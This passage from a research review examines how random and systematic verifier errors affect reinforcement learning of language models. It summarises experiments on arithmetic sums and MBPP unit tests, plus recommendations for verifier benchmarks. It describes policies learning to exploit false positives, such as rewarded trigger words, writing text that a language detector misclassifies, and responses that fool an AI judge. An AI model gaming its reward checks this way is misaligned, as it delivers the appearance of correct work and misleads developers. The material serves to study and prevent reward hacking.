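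### Errors a policy can learn to produce

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. A random error is equally likely for every correct response, and equally likely for every incorrect one. The probability of a systematic error depends on a feature of the question or response, such as format. A policy can learn to produce or avoid response features that lead to systematic errors, but it can't learn to cause random errors.

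The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo 3 7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly. They added errors to this verifier. The table shows how often each trained policy was right on new sums. Before training, with the same sampling settings, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo 16.2%.

| Errors added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo 3 7B (%) |
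|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a word that fits correct solutions | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a word tied to a faulty method | 0.6 | 2.0 |

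Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended well below the result it reached with an error-free verifier when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. When the verifier rejected a common format, it did little lasting harm because the policies learned to use another one.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. After about 50 steps, the verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every response, with a false positive rate (FPR) close to 1. Most groups then had identical rewards, and training stalled. The policies kept what they had already learned, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with getting it right.

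The word tied to a faulty method caused a collapse that *J* can't predict. The verifier accepted every correct response, so its FNR was zero and *J* could never be negative. But it also rewarded every response containing the word, while other responses earned a reward only if they were correct, which at first happened about one time in five. Training therefore favoured the word and the faulty method that came with it, which produced arbitrary answers.

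Egashira and colleagues measure how well a feature *t* goes with correct answers by its conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of responses with the feature, and *A*\*(*y*) is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give response *y*. In each of 51 more training runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a different three-word phrase chosen for that run. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while phrases with a positive one tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before doing any harm.

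A verifier with a lower error rate at the start of training can produce a worse policy. The researchers modified the verifier that accepted near misses to accept them only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

By contrast, one verifier rejected every response in English and so began with a false negative rate close to 1. A benchmark of English responses would have made it look useless. Both policies still learned after a delay, Qwen by answering in Chinese and OLMo by writing text that the language detector misclassified. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy has no way around the false negatives and gets no learning signal in that subject.

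The damage from a faulty verifier also depends on the policy being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word that had made the other two models collapse, so it trained almost normally with the same verifier.

These experiments used one arithmetic task and errors that the researchers designed, but the pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Verifiers with unplanned errors have caused similar problems. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Huang and colleagues' runs, the reward from a fine-tuned verifier diverged from true correctness at around step 450. They also cite Li, Wu and Liu, who trained policies against an AI judge on mathematics problems. Five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed after the policy found responses that the judge wrongly accepted. Because all ten runs used the same judge, measuring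 its accuracy before training could not have shown which runs would collapse.

Occasionally using a perfect verifier can limit the damage from a faulty one. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth training step, most runs that would have plateaued still improved, only later. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the feature the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work.

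### False positives in real test suites

A weak set of unit tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors are systematic too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such tests affect training. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that Zhang fixed the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks from the programming benchmark MBPP. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one version and from a separate set of about 105 tests per task in the other. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and used the larger test sets to grade both on tasks held out from training.

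The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the larger test sets, but the resulting policies were almost equally good on the held-out tasks. Policies trained with the larger test sets scored 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, which is within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The share of false positives among rewarded programs didn't grow detectably during training.

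Faults in the larger test sets made some correct programs look wrongly rewarded. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that 47.6% were actually wrong (95% interval, 36% to 61%). The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the review identified more faulty tests and other false alarms. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives each task produced during training. On tasks the check had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

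These errors probably did little harm because each was specific to one task. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, one feature earned a reward on every question, so a policy could learn it once and use it everywhere. The wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests shared no such feature, and the models were already writing them before reinforcement learning. Zhang's result comes from short training runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find a weakness that many tests share.

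### What a verifier benchmark would need to report

A developer needs a verifier's false positive and false negative rates to predict how it will affect training. VerifyBench's standard set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so a verifier's accuracy on it determines *J*, but not the two error rates. On VerifyBench-Hard, where 29% of responses are correct, accuracy alone doesn't determine *J*. With both rates, a developer could calculate *J* and estimate the verifier's accuracy for any mix of correct and incorrect responses.

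The rates should also be measured on responses from the policy being trained, because a verifier's FPR can rise from a low value to nearly 1 within 50 steps, and a faulty rule that ruins one policy may never affect another. Gupta and Joshi recommend doing this at the start and end of training. It requires a trusted way to grade a fairly large sample. If 10% of 1,000 responses are correct, an FNR of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points, because it is calculated from only the 100 correct responses. A fixed benchmark can't supply these measurements, but its makers could publish the grading procedure along with the test items.

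The hardest thing to report is whether the errors are systematic. Yan and colleagues give accuracy for each type of answer, which is useful for choosing a verifier. But the question determines whether the answer should be a number or a formula, while a policy can change the format, length, language and wording of its responses. A benchmark could report the FPR for responses with each of these features and check whether the feature is associated with correct or incorrect answers. A feature that raises the FPR on many different questions is a warning even if few responses have it yet. Gupta and Joshi also recommend deliberately searching for responses that a model-based verifier wrongly accepts, because an ordinary sample may contain none.

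Such checks cover only the features someone thinks to test, so developers also need to compare the training reward with a trusted measure of correctness during training. A growing gap between the two suggests that the policy is exploiting an error. A large but stable gap is harder to interpret, since Zhang's policies had a gap of about eight points but lost almost no performance on new tasks.
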